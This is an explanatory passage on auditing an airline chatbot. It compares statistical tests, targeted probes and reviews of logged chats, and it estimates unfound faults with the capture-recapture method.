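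Passing the audit takes much longer than failing it, since three wrong answers at the start are enough to fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the auditor has used up the budget, any valid test has at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring a pass, however good the system is, because the auditor might still find a problem. Once the budget is used up, a second score starts at 1 and rises with each right answer. If the auditor bets that the chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time, each right answer multiplies this score by 0.99/0.95, so a pass needs at least 73 more right answers.

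The reliability of a pass also depends on how the auditor chooses questions. In tests on science questions with an artificial weakness in chemistry, auditors who set their sampling plans in advance often missed the weakness and declared a pass. Auditors who adapted to earlier results found it much more often. The fastest verdicts took 15 to 25 questions, but they came from an auditor who already knew where the weakness was, so an airline can't count on needing so few.

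The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, above the required 83 per cent, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 per cent. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. All the auditors in these experiments were programs, and the researchers leave audits by people and programs together to future work.

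### How to spend 500 checks

Suppose the airline's staff have time for 500 checks this month, and grading a probe takes as long as reading a logged chat. The chatbot has an unforeseen fault that affects 0.15 per cent of conversations. The chance that 500 random logged chats include at least one example is 1 − 0.9985^500, or 53 per cent. Probes that don't cover the subject where the fault occurs will never find it, however many times the airline runs them.

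If the airline had foreseen the fault, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, ten probes would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding it. The airline could have used the other 490 checks for something else.

A real chatbot will have faults of both kinds. Suppose it has ten, each affecting 0.15 per cent of conversations and producing a wrong answer to 30 per cent of the relevant questions. The airline can think of 20 subjects the chatbot might get wrong, and five of the ten faults involve those subjects. The table shows how many faults the airline would find on average.

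| How the airline spends 500 checks | Foreseen faults found (of 5) | Unforeseen faults found (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 logged chats | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 25 probes on each of 20 subjects | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 probes on each subject and 300 logged chats | 4.9 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

The mixture finds more faults because the first few probes on a subject reveal most of what probing can find there. The exact split between probes and logged chats matters little. With five probes per subject and 400 logged chats, the airline would find 6.8 faults.

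Logged chats are less likely to include a fault when few customers ask the question that triggers it. If each fault affected only 0.015 per cent of conversations for this reason, 500 logged chats would have a 7 per cent chance of including a given fault. Ten probes would work as well as before, but only on the subjects the airline had thought of.

### Estimating what neither method found

Suppose the log audit finds 20 kinds of fault and the probe audit finds 15, with six in common, so the airline knows of 29 kinds. It can estimate how many more there are with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40 per cent of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake.

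Here the log audit found six of the 15 faults that the probes found, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the faults, there are 20/0.4 = 50, and neither method has found 21 of them. The general formula for this capture–recapture estimate is:

estimated total = (found by logs × found by probes) / found by both

With so few shared faults, the estimate is very rough. Five shared faults would have given 60, and seven would have given 43. A common formula for the 95 per cent range gives about 35 to 80. The number of shared faults also depends on someone's judgement about which faults are the same. For example, "invites late refund claims" and "gives a wrong refund deadline" could be one fault or two.

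A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a fault found by one method is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 60 faults. Thirty appear when customers phrase common questions in odd ways, and the log audit finds half of these while the probes find a tenth. The other 30 are on rare subjects, and there the probes find half and the log audit a tenth. Each method finds 18 faults, with three in common on average, so the formula gives 108, nearly twice the true number.

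The estimate can also be too low. If 30 of the 60 faults are obvious and each method finds 80 per cent of them, while the other 30 are subtle and each method finds 10 per cent, the estimate is about 37. Faults that neither method can detect, such as a mistake in the policy that both teams treat as correct, don't affect the estimate.

Estimating each kind of fault separately would fix the first example, but each estimate would then be based on one or two shared faults.

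The airline also has to make its count before the two teams share their findings. If the probe team first turns all 20 logged faults into probes and confirms them, it will have found 29 faults, including all 20 from the logs. The formula then gives 20 × 29/20 = 29, which would mean no faults were left to find.
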